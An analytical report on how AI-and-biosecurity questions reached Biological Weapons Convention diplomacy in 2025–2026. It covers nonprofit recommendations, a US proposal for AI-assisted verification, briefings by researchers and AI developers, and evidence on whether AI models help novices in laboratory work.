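| Announcement by NTI | Governments and private funders | Pay for guardrails for biological AI tools | None |
| Announcement by NTI | Public and private funders of the life sciences | Consider safety and security when choosing projects | None |
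| Announcement by NTI | Governments | Promote best practices through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives | None |
| Recommendations of INHR | Governments, at home | Train specialists, test the most capable models, screen DNA orders and name an agency responsible for AI and biology | None |
| Recommendations of INHR | Governments, with each other | Share information about threats and explore international agreements | None |
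| Recommendations of INHR | Governments, as States parties | Consider a mechanism for scientific support | Would give States parties expert advice on AI |

Delegates should not have counted the two texts as independent opinions. Five of the organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations also had a staff member among the signatories of the Forum's statement. Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University, who signed the statement, spoke at INHR's launch, as did R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian general. NTI lists both men as members of its Forum. This overlap probably made the two groups' advice more consistent, but it also means a fairly small circle of experts produced much of it.

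### Whether any state took up the texts

No government is known to have repeated, cited or sponsored either text. Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events cover both sessions and mention neither text. A working paper may still cite one of them, since states parties submitted dozens of papers to the annual meeting on 15 December. Some of these were speeches that states could not deliver because a Russian procedural objection ended the meeting the same day.

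In August, at least, delegates had time to bring up the Forum's statement. They finished discussing science and technology by lunchtime on the second day, and the chair moved on to the next topic early. Many delegates were also needed elsewhere in the building, where negotiations on a plastics treaty were failing. Those who spoke mostly supported the chair's proposals on science, and some asked for "technology-agnostic" wording that would not go out of date. Delegates who wanted such wording had a reason not to mention a statement about one technology, even if they fully agreed with it.

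Helen Clark, one of the statement's signatories, addressed delegates at the official meeting in a short video message two days before NTI's panel. She spoke about the lessons of COVID-19 and the treaty's lack of money, staff and independent verification. Guthrie's summary of the message does not mention AI or the statement. Both the message and the summary were brief, but the omission suggests that even a supporter of the statement thought other subjects were more urgent for the BWC when addressing its delegates.

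INHR launched *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025) at a worse time, 9:00 on the final morning of the December session. Zhang, Panwar and Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins had to introduce its twenty recommendations in 45 minutes, with Eric Richardson of INHR moderating. The four co-sponsors were all nongovernmental. By then the Working Group had been reading the chair's draft report line by line for four days. It had dealt with the section on scientific developments on Monday and Tuesday, and it spent Friday on international cooperation without reaching the annex on the science mechanism.

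The rules that week also made it hard to introduce new ideas. The chair discouraged general statements, so delegates had no natural occasion to praise a report. From Tuesday, he dropped any amendment that only one delegation supported. A government that wanted to use INHR's wording would have needed another government's support and a paragraph that was still under discussion. The group failed to finish, however, and the chair announced another session for February 2026, which gave INHR another chance.

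INHR's participants may have had some influence before the launch. The working group had consulted experts at the BWC during 2025, perhaps in August, and participants could have spoken to their own governments at any time. But any effect on the chair's draft can't be distinguished from what States parties already wanted. The most prominent supporter of AI at the BWC that month was the United States government, which had its own proposal to use AI for verification.

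### Ready wording and its limits

The best argument for publishing such texts is that diplomats sometimes need them. A delegate who has to cover every topic alone is unlikely to know how to write a rule for desktop DNA machines. INHR's text gives her a starting point and a glossary. She can also say that institutions in China, India and the United States endorsed it, which makes it harder for another delegation to dismiss the text as one bloc's project.

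The Tianjin guidelines show that scholars' recommendations can win government support. Scholars at Tianjin University drafted a model code of conduct for biological scientists, which China and Pakistan submitted as an official working paper to the BWC's Eighth Review Conference in 2016. From January 2021, the Tianjin scholars reworked it into the guidelines with Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP). IAP reports that they kept in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. The United States then supported endorsing the guidelines at the 2022 Review Conference, and the chair's draft report in December 2025 included a paragraph endorsing them. Two of the institutions behind the guidelines, the Tianjin centre and Johns Hopkins, co-sponsored INHR's launch, and INHR cites the guidelines as a useful precedent.

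The same case shows that expert agreement guarantees little. On 8 December, four days before INHR's launch, the American delegation said it could not accept a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin guidelines and no others. Guthrie attributed this to political change in the United States. American scholars had helped write the guidelines and American diplomats had promoted them, but neither could bind a later administration. The signatories of the Forum's statement are even less able to bind their governments, since they do not speak for their own employers.

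Neither group brought together the countries whose disagreement mattered most. Chinese and American experts worked together on both texts, but according to Guthrie, Russia and Iran were the countries that had blocked consensus at the BWC in recent years. No Iranian institution endorsed INHR's recommendations or appears in the Forum's list of affiliations. The one Russian endorsement of INHR's recommendations, from St Petersburg State University, is missing from the second version. That is a loss for INHR, because the endorsement would have been worth more in Geneva than several additional American ones.

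The requests were also hard to advance in Geneva because nearly all of them concern things a government can do at home, through ministries of science, health or industry that rarely send anyone to the BWC. They could still have been made relevant there. Article IV of the treaty obliges each State party to take any necessary measures to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, and national implementation was on the Working Group's agenda. NTI or INHR could have presented DNA screening as one of those measures and offered delegates a modest paragraph for that part of the draft, which a friendly government could have proposed.

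The Forum's later work depends less on finding such a government. Through the Forum, NTI and Concordia AI have set up a working group on testing AI systems for dangerous biological capabilities. The group is for organisations in China, the EU, Britain and the United States that develop or run such tests. They can compare methods without a BWC decision.

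## The United States' proposal to use AI for verification, 2025–2026

The United States government wanted to use AI to check whether countries were complying with the BWC, whereas nonprofits mostly came to Geneva to warn delegates about AI. President Donald Trump announced the idea in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He promised to lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". His officials then promoted it at lunchtime events like those nonprofits hold, first in December 2025 and again, with Germany, in August 2026.

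### The speech

The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss verification since. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons. He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and accused many countries of continuing dangerous research on man-made pathogens. He didn't explain what the system would examine, who would run it or whether it would involve inspections.

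Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan afterwards, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post on The Trench by Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. Zanders studied the video and transcript and concluded that the passage on verification was scripted, so the whole administration had probably approved it. Trump improvised at length about nuclear weapons and AI but added nothing about verification. Zanders also repeated an unconfirmed Geneva rumour that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. If true, this would explain the emphasis on laboratory research and the lack of background papers.

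Russia called the proposal "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*), but this praise did not commit it to anything. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found both strong scepticism and significant enthusiasm among BWC experts about AI's usefulness, but found nobody who thought it could solve the verification problem alone. He advised diplomats to worry less about the technical details and to use the president's interest while it lasted. For example, they could ask for American AI tools to help poorer countries with biomedical research and their yearly declarations. When he wrote on 4 December, the administration had taken no further public action.

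### The December 2025 side event

The American mission in Geneva briefed several governments shortly before that month's meetings. One person who attended told Zanders that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked substance. The United States did not submit a working paper on the proposal to the Working Group, which met from 8 to 12 December.

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, presented the initiative on 15 December in Room V of the Palais des Nations. The first question on the United States' flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?", so the organisers seem to have expected beginners.

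DiNanno suggested that AI could improve the screening of DNA orders and help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and trace its source. He said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", which was much weaker than Trump's promise. He returned to verification in his final paragraph, calling for new thinking without mentioning AI.

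The other speakers came from the Departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy. They talked about uses such as drug development and real-time monitoring of pandemics, and hardly mentioned verification. The Energy Department's scientific adviser did raise the relevant problem of keeping AI tools reliable as new ones replace the old. When a representative of a nongovernmental organisation asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and maintain confidence in it, the speakers sidestepped the questions, according to The Trench.

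Richard Guthrie was less critical in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). He wrote that there were "many aspects unresolved" but that DiNanno's attendance showed how much political attention the proposal was getting. Zanders could recall only three earlier visits by American officials of DiNanno's rank or higher, in 2001, 2009 and 2011, and those officials had all addressed the official meeting.

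DiNanno may have chosen a side event because Russia could not stop one with procedural objections. Russia's objections cut short that day's official meeting, and delegates had faced the same objections in the previous two years.

### How AI could help check compliance

Outside experts have described in more detail what such a system might do. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a process that starts with information governments and companies have already released, including the yearly declarations, laws, budgets, procurement notices, scientific papers, patents and trade data. The documents come in many languages and formats, so a language model would first extract comparable facts from each one, such as a laboratory's name and the kind of work it does.

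Other software would then compare each laboratory or country with its own past and flag unusual changes, such as a sharp shift in purchases or a sudden drop in publications from a normally productive institute. A human analyst would review each flag. If the analyst couldn't explain the change, their government could ask the other country about it under Article V of the treaty, which provides for consultations between States parties.

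In a hypothetical case, a veterinary institute that has published about ten papers a year on a livestock virus publishes nothing for two years, while procurement notices show that it has bought much larger fermenters (tanks for growing microbes). Either change alone could easily go unnoticed, but software that reads both sources would flag the combination. An analyst might then find that the institute has won a contract to make a vaccine for a customer that restricts publication. If she finds no such explanation, she has reason to ask questions but no proof of a violation, because the fermenters may still have a peaceful purpose.

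The main advantage is that software can process far more documents than any team of analysts. It also does not require foreign inspectors to enter laboratories. If States parties agreed to a visit, or the UN Secretary-General investigated an alleged attack, AI might also help investigators plan their work from satellite images and distinguish an engineered outbreak from a natural one.

More modestly, each government could use AI to check its own declaration before sending it. In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) describe software that could compare a draft with earlier years and flag a missing laboratory or an outdated law. Of the treaty's 189 States parties, 136 have submitted at least one declaration since 2020, but only 60 have done so every year. By mid-2025, 35 had never submitted one.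 Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to a lack of staff and administrative continuity, which software could partly relieve, and much less to political resistance. They found that nobody had yet used AI for such checks.

### Why detection is much harder

Investigators have confirmed only a few secret biological weapons programmes since 1972, including those of the Soviet Union and Iraq, so developers have few examples from which a model could learn to recognise one. These programmes also left few of the digital records that today's software would read. Banks, by comparison, can train models to detect card fraud using millions of past payments that they know to be honest or fraudulent. Developers can avoid the shortage of examples by training software to recognise normal activity and flag everything else, but much unusual biology is new research, and a careful weapons programme would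 try to look normal.

False alarms would be a serious problem even for a very accurate system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 laboratories and factories worldwide could contribute to a biological weapons programme and that 10 of them do. If the software correctly flags 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 9 sites that contribute to a programme and about 400 that don't.

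| | Sites | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 10 | 9 |
| Innocent | 19,990 | about 400 |
| Total | 20,000 | about 409 |

Only 9 of the 409 flags, or about 2%, would be for guilty sites, and the software would miss the tenth guilty site. If engineers cut the rate of false alarms to 0.2%, the software would still flag about 40 innocent sites, more than four for every guilty site it caught. And with so few known programmes to test the software on, nobody could be confident that it caught 90% of guilty sites.

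A second, independent check would help. If it were as accurate as the first and analysts pursued only the sites flagged by both, they would be left with about eight guilty sites and eight innocent ones. In practice, the two checks would seldom be independent, because a laboratory doing unusual but legitimate work will probably look odd in both its purchases and its publications.

This is a good reason to treat AI as one source of evidence among several. Filippa Lentzos, a scholar at King's College London, made a similar argument to the General Assembly's disarmament committee less than four weeks after Trump's speech (*Statement on Biological Weapons*, 2025). She wanted verification to combine declarations, consultations and, when necessary, on-site assessments. AI could add to these but not replace them. She cited a study by King's and VERTIC, a London verification nonprofit, which found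 that no single measure could ensure compliance. Unlike Trump, who had begun with the tool, she wanted governments and outside experts to define the aims of verification before designing tools for it.

The public data is uneven because most countries either restrict access to their declarations or submit none. The Georgetown article cites an annual report by the treaty's secretariat, which found that 113 States parties had submitted declarations and 74 of them had restricted access to theirs. That leaves 39 public declarations, from about a fifth of the treaty's members. A system that relied on public data would examine those countries most closely and could penalise them for their openness, and governments might respond by publishing less. Access to the restricted declarations would reduce the problem but would not help with countries that submit nothing.

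Some governments would object to a verification system controlled by the United States or by a single company, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. This weakens Fluegel's suggestion that diplomats win Trump's support by presenting the project as an export of American AI, because other governments could distrust the system for being American. An international operator would be more acceptable, but the BWC has no verification body, and Smith and colleagues note that it also lacks agreed procedures for assessing or contesting the results of an AI analysis. A hostile government could also plant false documents to incriminate a rival.

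Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, were more optimistic, but they set demanding conditions: purpose-built systems that outsiders could audit, sustained human oversight and international standards. The Georgetown proposal adds a right of reply, under which a country would receive the reasons for a flag and could answer in writing before anyone took the matter further.

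The same article recommends a voluntary one-year pilot based on declarations and other open sources. The pilot's organisers would measure whether declarations became more complete, how many questions the flags prompted and whether participants considered the process fair. This would usefully test AI as an aid to reporting, but it would show very little about whether the system could find a hidden weapons programme, because the volunteers would probably not include a government that had one.

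### The August 2026 event with Germany

American officials had lowered their ambitions by their next side event, "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools", which the United States and Germany held on 19 August 2026, during the Working Group's ninth session. Neither the title nor the description on the UNODA page mentions verification. The organisers promised to discuss practical uses in the near term and further opportunities "once AI models are more mature" and more data is available. The plan was realistic, and in it the organisers implicitly conceded that much of the data for the system Trump had announced did not yet exist.

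American delegates were also cautious about verification in the negotiations. In February they proposed limiting future talks on verification to Articles I and II, and two days before the August event they raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft report, according to CBW Events.

Germany's involvement showed that at least one other government would publicly support the practical part of the idea. One of the panellists, Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg, had briefed the InterAcademy Partnership's trial science panel on AI and the BWC in Trieste in 2024. Two days after the American and German event, he spoke at an event on practical tools for transparency run by UNIDIR and the treaty's secretariat. VERTIC and RAND also had speakers there.

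### What nonprofits contributed

Researchers had proposed some of the methods well before Trump's speech. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) discussed new opportunities to use open sources for verification. James Revill worked for UNIDIR, a UN body, but the philanthropic organisation Effective Giving supported the article. NTI had recommended using AI to look for signs of illicit weapons work in a report on transparency in bioscience. It also held a side event on transparency in Geneva in August 2025, the month before the speech.

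The timing fits the possibility that NTI could have influenced the proposal, but little else suggests that it did. NTI wrote about transparency and "meaningful signals", while Trump promised enforcement and verification. No American official is known to have credited NTI. The administration had also published an AI Action Plan in July, so it had its own reasons to look for impressive uses of AI.

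Nonprofits contributed more after the speech, when they and university researchers supplied much of the explanation the government had not given. NTI welcomed the announcement, said it was pursuing its own pilot, and added four older requests, for better declarations, an international process for assessing how countries comply, a stronger secretariat and a regular review of science. Adding them to its response was sensible, since only the science review was likely to attract much attention as an AI proposal.

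Official backing clearly brought the proposal more attention. NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) covered it on the day of the speech, and specialists in several countries published responses. Guthrie described the December side event as a notable part of the day, although his daily reports had not mentioned the expert texts that NTI and INHR presented in Geneva that year. The attention was probably due more to Trump and DiNanno than to the quality of the proposal, which was much less detailed than INHR's twenty recommendations.

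The United States, unlike a nonprofit, could also have submitted a working paper, but it had not submitted one to the August 2026 session when it opened, eleven months after the speech. The only government working paper submitted to the session by then was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

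## Briefings for delegates by researchers and AI companies, 2025–2026

UN officials arranged an online briefing on AI for BWC delegates in November 2025, and none of the four speakers worked for a company that builds AI models. By August 2026, delegates could put questions to staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The company staff had seen more of the evidence than the researchers had, but their employers had a greater stake in what governments believed.

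### Researchers on biological design tools

UNIDIR held the November briefing with the treaty's secretariat, the ISU. It took place on the 26th, twelve days before the Working Group's seventh session opened. According to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges*, the subject was AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms. The speakers were:

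- Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience;
- Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, who had contributed to RAND's proceedings of the Paris workshop;
- Geoffrey Otim, the founder of SynBio Africa;
- Yensi Flores Bueso, a researcher at University College Cork and a science adviser to the UN Secretary-General.

They made recommendations and took questions. UNIDIR published a recording, but its written summary doesn't list the recommendations. The briefing was part of a series on emerging technologies run by UNIDIR and the ISU, so the nonprofits supplied expertise on a subject that UN bodies had already chosen.

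Two months later, in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) told a webinar that design tools present "a different threat surface" from language models. The difference matters for safeguards because a chatbot can refuse a request that describes a harmful aim, but someone using a design tool may enter only a protein sequence, which doesn't show what they want it for.

On 21 August 2026, a RAND researcher presented delegates with RAND's Risk Index Observatory, which grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk. UNIDIR describes the aim as spotting the most dangerous capabilities early without restricting all research of this kind.

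Other researchers at that session had concrete ideas for verification, which American officials had mostly lacked. VERIBIO, a project at two Hamburg universities, is training an AI model to recognise the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. If the fingerprint changes unexpectedly, someone may have replaced the strain with one that makes a harmful agent. The researchers want to detect such changes without exposing the manufacturer's trade secrets. The work is at an early stage and would need access to the factory, which no State party currently has to give.

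VERTIC and King's College London borrowed a method from nuclear inspections. They mapped the steps by which a state might acquire an agent and turn it into a weapon, listed what an outsider could observe at each step, and asked which monitoring measures would detect it. When they compared the results with the yearly declarations, they found significant gaps.

### Early mornings in December, and a regulator in February

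At 9:00 on 10 December 2025, an hour before the day's negotiations, delegates could attend a session on recent research into AI tools and biological weapons. The United Nations' *AIxBio Tools and Biological Weapons*, an entry in its online timetable, gives a time and place but no organiser or speakers. The organiser remains unidentified, and the title does not settle the question because both NTI and INHR used the term "AIxBio" that year. The United Nations' *AI and the BWC*, the entry for a 45-minute session at 9:00 the next morning, also lists no organiser or speakers. INHR launched its recommendations at 9:00 on 12 December, the third consecutive morning with an AI session.

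The negotiators had little chance to use what they heard. On 10 December they spent all six hours of plenary time reading the chair's draft report and got through about a page and a half, according to CBW Events' *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (2025). Guthrie doesn't mention the morning session there. The debate came closest to that session's subject when Mexico proposed that a future group on verification should be able to draw on the science mechanism's work. Delegates reached no conclusion, and the chair asked Mexico, Pakistan and Russia to write a new version.

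UNIDIR and the ISU held another briefing on AI on 5 February 2026, this time about the most advanced general-purpose models. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* lists Friederike Grosse-Holz as a speaker. She was from the AI safety unit in the EU's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for such models. The other listed speakers came from the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge.

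The organisers asked for practical steps for each problem and hoped to inform the Friends of the Chair on science and technology. That was a more direct route to the negotiation than most side events have. But the chair had already written a draft decision on the science mechanism, and nothing in the published summary suggests that the briefing changed it.

### A simulated outbreak, 17 August 2026

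On the first day of the August session, UNODA and AI Safety Asia invited delegates to *Outbreak Unknown*, a simulated biological crisis. Working in teams, participants responded to a fast-moving health emergency with incomplete information and competing priorities. A closing discussion connected the exercise to current debates in the BWC. The exercise required no technical background and was part of a series funded by the European Union.

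UNODA published the plan, but there is no known account of what the teams decided. The plan also omits AI's role in the outbreak. This matters because if the game's designers let its imaginary AI design a working pathogen in an afternoon, players may come away thinking that a real model can too.

A game has one advantage over a lecture for diplomats, because they have to make decisions. A diplomat might have to choose whether to share samples with a country she suspects of causing the outbreak, and discover that she doesn't know whom to ask for scientific advice. That introduces the case for an advisory mechanism better than a slide about protein design. But places were limited, so only a small part of the meeting could take part in the exercise. The chair already knew about the subject and had spoken about AI-designed viruses that morning.

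RAND planned to present the findings of its own exercise on 21 August. Players in the exercise had to detect a biological event and work out who was responsible when new technology made the evidence ambiguous. RAND aimed the exercise at the parts of the draft report on science advice and on assistance after an attack. The event was at the same time as the UNIDIR session in which another RAND researcher was speaking.

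### OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory in Geneva

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held a briefing in Geneva on 20 August 2026 called "Frontier AI and Emerging Biological Risk". Three of the four speakers worked for AI developers: Sam Arnett of OpenAI, Justin Taylor of Anthropic and Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute that develops large models. The fourth, Tom Inglesby, directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

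No public record of the discussion is known, so the programme is the only evidence of what the speakers meant to cover. The Simon Institute promised delegates a "state of the science". Speakers would explain which capabilities and limits of current AI systems matter for biological risk, how fast these are changing, and what the evidence does not yet support. This would be followed by a discussion of how governments and the BWC might respond.

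The speakers had 45 minutes, or seven or eight minutes each if they left a third of the time for questions. Taylor probably had some practice already. The Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* lists him, with the job title "CBRNE Safeguards" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats), on a Washington panel with a different OpenAI employee. That panel was given 65 minutes to discuss where AI might help somebody make a biological weapon, what safety tests had found and how to talk about such findings without spreading dangerous information.

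In a public briefing, a company cannot explain exactly which laboratory problem its model solves without drawing attention to the answer, so delegates would have had to accept some of the most important claims without details.

The audience was potentially good. The ISU's sponsorship programme had brought 33 experts from developing countries to the session, many of whom would rarely get to question an AI company at home. The briefing also ended at a convenient time, 15 minutes before the day's official meeting, but the International Federation of Biosafety Associations had an event in the next room at the same hour.

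Delegates negotiating the science mechanism could have gone directly from the briefing to their closed talks. According to CBW Events, the texts they agreed that day covered how long temporary working groups could last and how to appoint the mechanism's office-holders. These questions had been open for months and have no particular connection to AI. Guthrie's report on the day doesn't mention the briefing.

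### Whether AI helps novices

The Simon Institute claimed in the first sentence of its notice that frontier AI was "beginning to lower the tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to misuse. Planning means knowing which steps to take and in what order, much of which a person can learn from text. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people usually acquire by doing the work, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy or that a tube has sat on the bench too long.

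The evidence on planning and written advice is fairly strong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people using its Claude Opus 4 model performed 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This result led Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards. However, the o3 test measured only answers to questions, and the volunteers in Anthropic's trial wrote plans that they never tried to carry out.

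In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or ordinary internet access. Participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

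These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, AI's true effect on the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled a small chance of success.

A real improvement can be hard to detect when a procedure has many steps. Suppose a task has five independent steps and a beginner has a 58% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.58⁵, or about 6.6%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 66%, the chance of finishing nearly doubles, to about 12.5%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

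The trial showed some sign of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant either, so they justify a larger trial but are not yet strong enough evidence to base policy on.

Anthropic has made more worrying statements about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities, tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

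These statements are compatible with the trial's results. Anthropic was describing a model about a year newer than those Hong and colleagues tested, and the help it could give people with money and, presumably, trained staff. A group that already has a competent virologist doesn't need a chatbot to teach it basic lab technique. But it might save months if a model found the fault in a failed experiment, and o3 did well on a similar task in a written test.

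The developers that added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices were applying a different standard of proof from scientists running trials. The scientists test whether the data show that AI helps, while cautious developers add safeguards unless the data show that it doesn't. After an inconclusive result, a scientist can therefore be right to report no significant difference and a developer right to keep the restrictions.

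No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models is known. Repeating the same trial with those models would leave some questions unanswered, because people are starting to connect AI agents to specialised biological tools. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned, as INHR had in December 2025, that testing the agents and tools separately can fail to show what they can do together.

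The Simon Institute's claim was better supported for planning than for tacit knowledge. The most direct published evidence on tacit knowledge was a trial that found no significant effect. The company speakers may have had newer results. If so, delegates needed to know how many people took part, what they had to do and who judged the outcome. Without those details, delegates could easily have mistaken a high score on a written test for laboratory skill.

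### What the companies know and what they want

There is a good case for inviting the companies anyway, because their staff can test models before release and with safeguards turned off. They can also see which dangerous requests their filters catch, which would give them some idea of what users are trying to do. BWC delegates see none of this, and outside researchers see little of it unless a company shares it.

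The companies also control who else can examine their models. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The decision was unrelated to biology and may well have been right, but it also meant that fewer outsiders could check the company's claims about the model's other abilities.

It is hard to know whether a company would understate or overstate a danger, because it could benefit from either. Understating the danger may help it avoid regulation, while overstating it makes its product sound powerful and may encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Delegates therefore can't correct for bias by discounting everything the companies say by a fixed amount.

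*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, traces some of the policy interest in AI and biorisk to a flurry of news stories that often featured the heads of companies and think tanks. On that account, their influence on the subject went back years, and the Geneva briefing was a more direct form of it.

The AI companies' main public request in 2026 was for laws that would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting such laws in June, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026). The policy is sensible, and NTI, which has no AI models to sell, had recommended it in 2023. Still, DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost, rather than the AI companies. A delegate who heard the same request in Geneva would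 have had good reason to ask what the companies thought governments should require of AI developers.

The Simon Institute's choice of speakers reduced the problem somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and a Chinese laboratory has little reason to help American companies promote their products, so a warning that all three accepted would deserve more weight than one from a single company. But all three develop AI, so they might also agree on claims that benefit AI developers in general. Inglesby could challenge them on the biology but had no obvious way to check their unpublished tests.

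A written record of the Simon Institute's briefing would have helped more. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026) summarises a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists held with the Future of Life Institute in June 2025. Experts from industry, universities and government attended, and anyone can cite or dispute the published findings and policy options. A delegate who missed the Simon Institute's briefing has nothing comparable to send home, and nobody can check in a year whether the companies' forecasts were right.

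The proposed science mechanism could eventually provide a better setting. Delegates have long agreed that its experts should act as individuals and not for whoever employs or nominates them. On 18 August, two days before the companies' briefing, delegates discussed a paragraph that would require experts to declare conflicts of interest. Some asked what would happen if an expert failed to declare one, and whether the nominating government would be at fault, but neither question was settled. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, thought the threat to an expert's reputation and future funding was enough to make people take such declarations seriously.

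That may be true of an academic who hopes to join other committees, but it is less clearly true of an AI company's employee, whose career depends mostly on the company. Yet such an employee might be the best-informed candidate, and a committee that excluded all of them would have to rely on what their employers chose to publish. It could instead invite company staff to give evidence, ask to see the test data and leave the conclusions to members with no stake in the result.

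## How far AI reached the convention's official documents

By August 2026 the chair had mentioned AI in opening remarks at the BWC, but the recommendations that governments were negotiating there probably did not mention it. Delegates had not necessarily ignored AI, since some wanted wording general enough to cover any new technology. Most of the remaining arguments were about trade, money and the power to block decisions, which governments had been disputing since long before AI became a concern.

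### AI in the record since 2022

The Working Group's 2022 mandate does not mention AI. UNODA lists one working paper for the group's first session, in March 2023. It came from Russia and has a very general title, about topics for the group to consider.

Meyer, the chair of the BWC Working Group, also used general terms in the draft final report he submitted in October 2025. The closest reference to AI in its seven recommendations on science is the phrase "emerging and converging technologies". Under the draft, governments would watch such technologies continuously, share their views on the risks and opportunities, and use horizon scanning to get early warning of misuse. The ISU, the treaty's secretariat, would collect opinions from a regionally balanced set of experts and could organise panels.

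All of this can apply to AI. A government could cite the paragraph on preventing misuse to justify requiring developers to test biological design tools before release. But a government could also comply without doing anything about AI, because the recommendations mostly encourage action and set no minimum.

The latest known draft is BWC/WG/9/CRP.1/Rev.7, which the ISU circulated on 27 August 2026. It probably uses the same general phrases. Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events on the August session, and his reports on the February session, describe no proposal to name AI in the text. But delegates revised the draft many times after October 2025 and may have added a brief reference that he left out.

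The best-known government statements on AI and the treaty, President Trump's speech and the American side events, are not in the BWC's record. The natural place for a government to raise AI officially was the general debate at the annual Meeting of States Parties in December 2025, but the meeting closed on its first day and states submitted their speeches in writing. The American proposal was less than three months old, so at least one of the meeting's 44 working papers probably mentioned AI, but nobody debated the papers.

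The Working Group itself received only four working papers that month, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By then it was editing a text line by line, and a new paper on AI would have had no obvious place in the schedule.

The clearest change is in officials' statements. In December 2025 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the BWC Working Group in a video message that existing measures were "ill-equipped to respond" to the threats from rapid scientific advances. Meyer spoke of preventing weapons based on disease, "whether conceived with old tools or with new ones". Guthrie's summary in CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) does not record either of them naming AI.

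Eight months later, on 17 August 2026, Meyer did mention AI, citing recent reports that scientists had used it to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said this opened important opportunities for science and medicine, but warned that governments might fall behind in understanding the technology and preventing its misuse. "Closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters," he told delegates.

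Meyer used AI as an argument for finishing the report they already had and did not ask for a new paragraph about it. He spoke in the morning, before any of that session's side events, so none of them can have prompted him. Earlier briefings may have made him more alert to the subject, but the news reports he cited are enough to explain why he raised it.

### AI on the lunchtime programme

AI was easier to find at side events. UNODA's page for December 2024 lists 20 events, and the descriptions of two mention AI. One was the InterAcademy Partnership's presentation of its trial science panel.

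The other, on 6 December, was an event by IBBIS, the biosecurity standards body, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. It focused mainly on the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of discovering a new pandemic threat. The organisers thought security officials knew too little about the plan, which would help against natural, accidental or deliberate outbreaks. They also wanted to raise awareness of AI biosecurity risks and discuss AI governance, early warning and ways to trace an attack.

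Two of the five listed speakers, Richard Hatchett of CEPI and Piers Millett of IBBIS, came from the organisers. The other three, including Nakamitsu and the former NATO chief Jens Stoltenberg, are listed only as "invited". The event was at the same time as a UNIDIR panel on verification, the most disputed subject in the negotiations.

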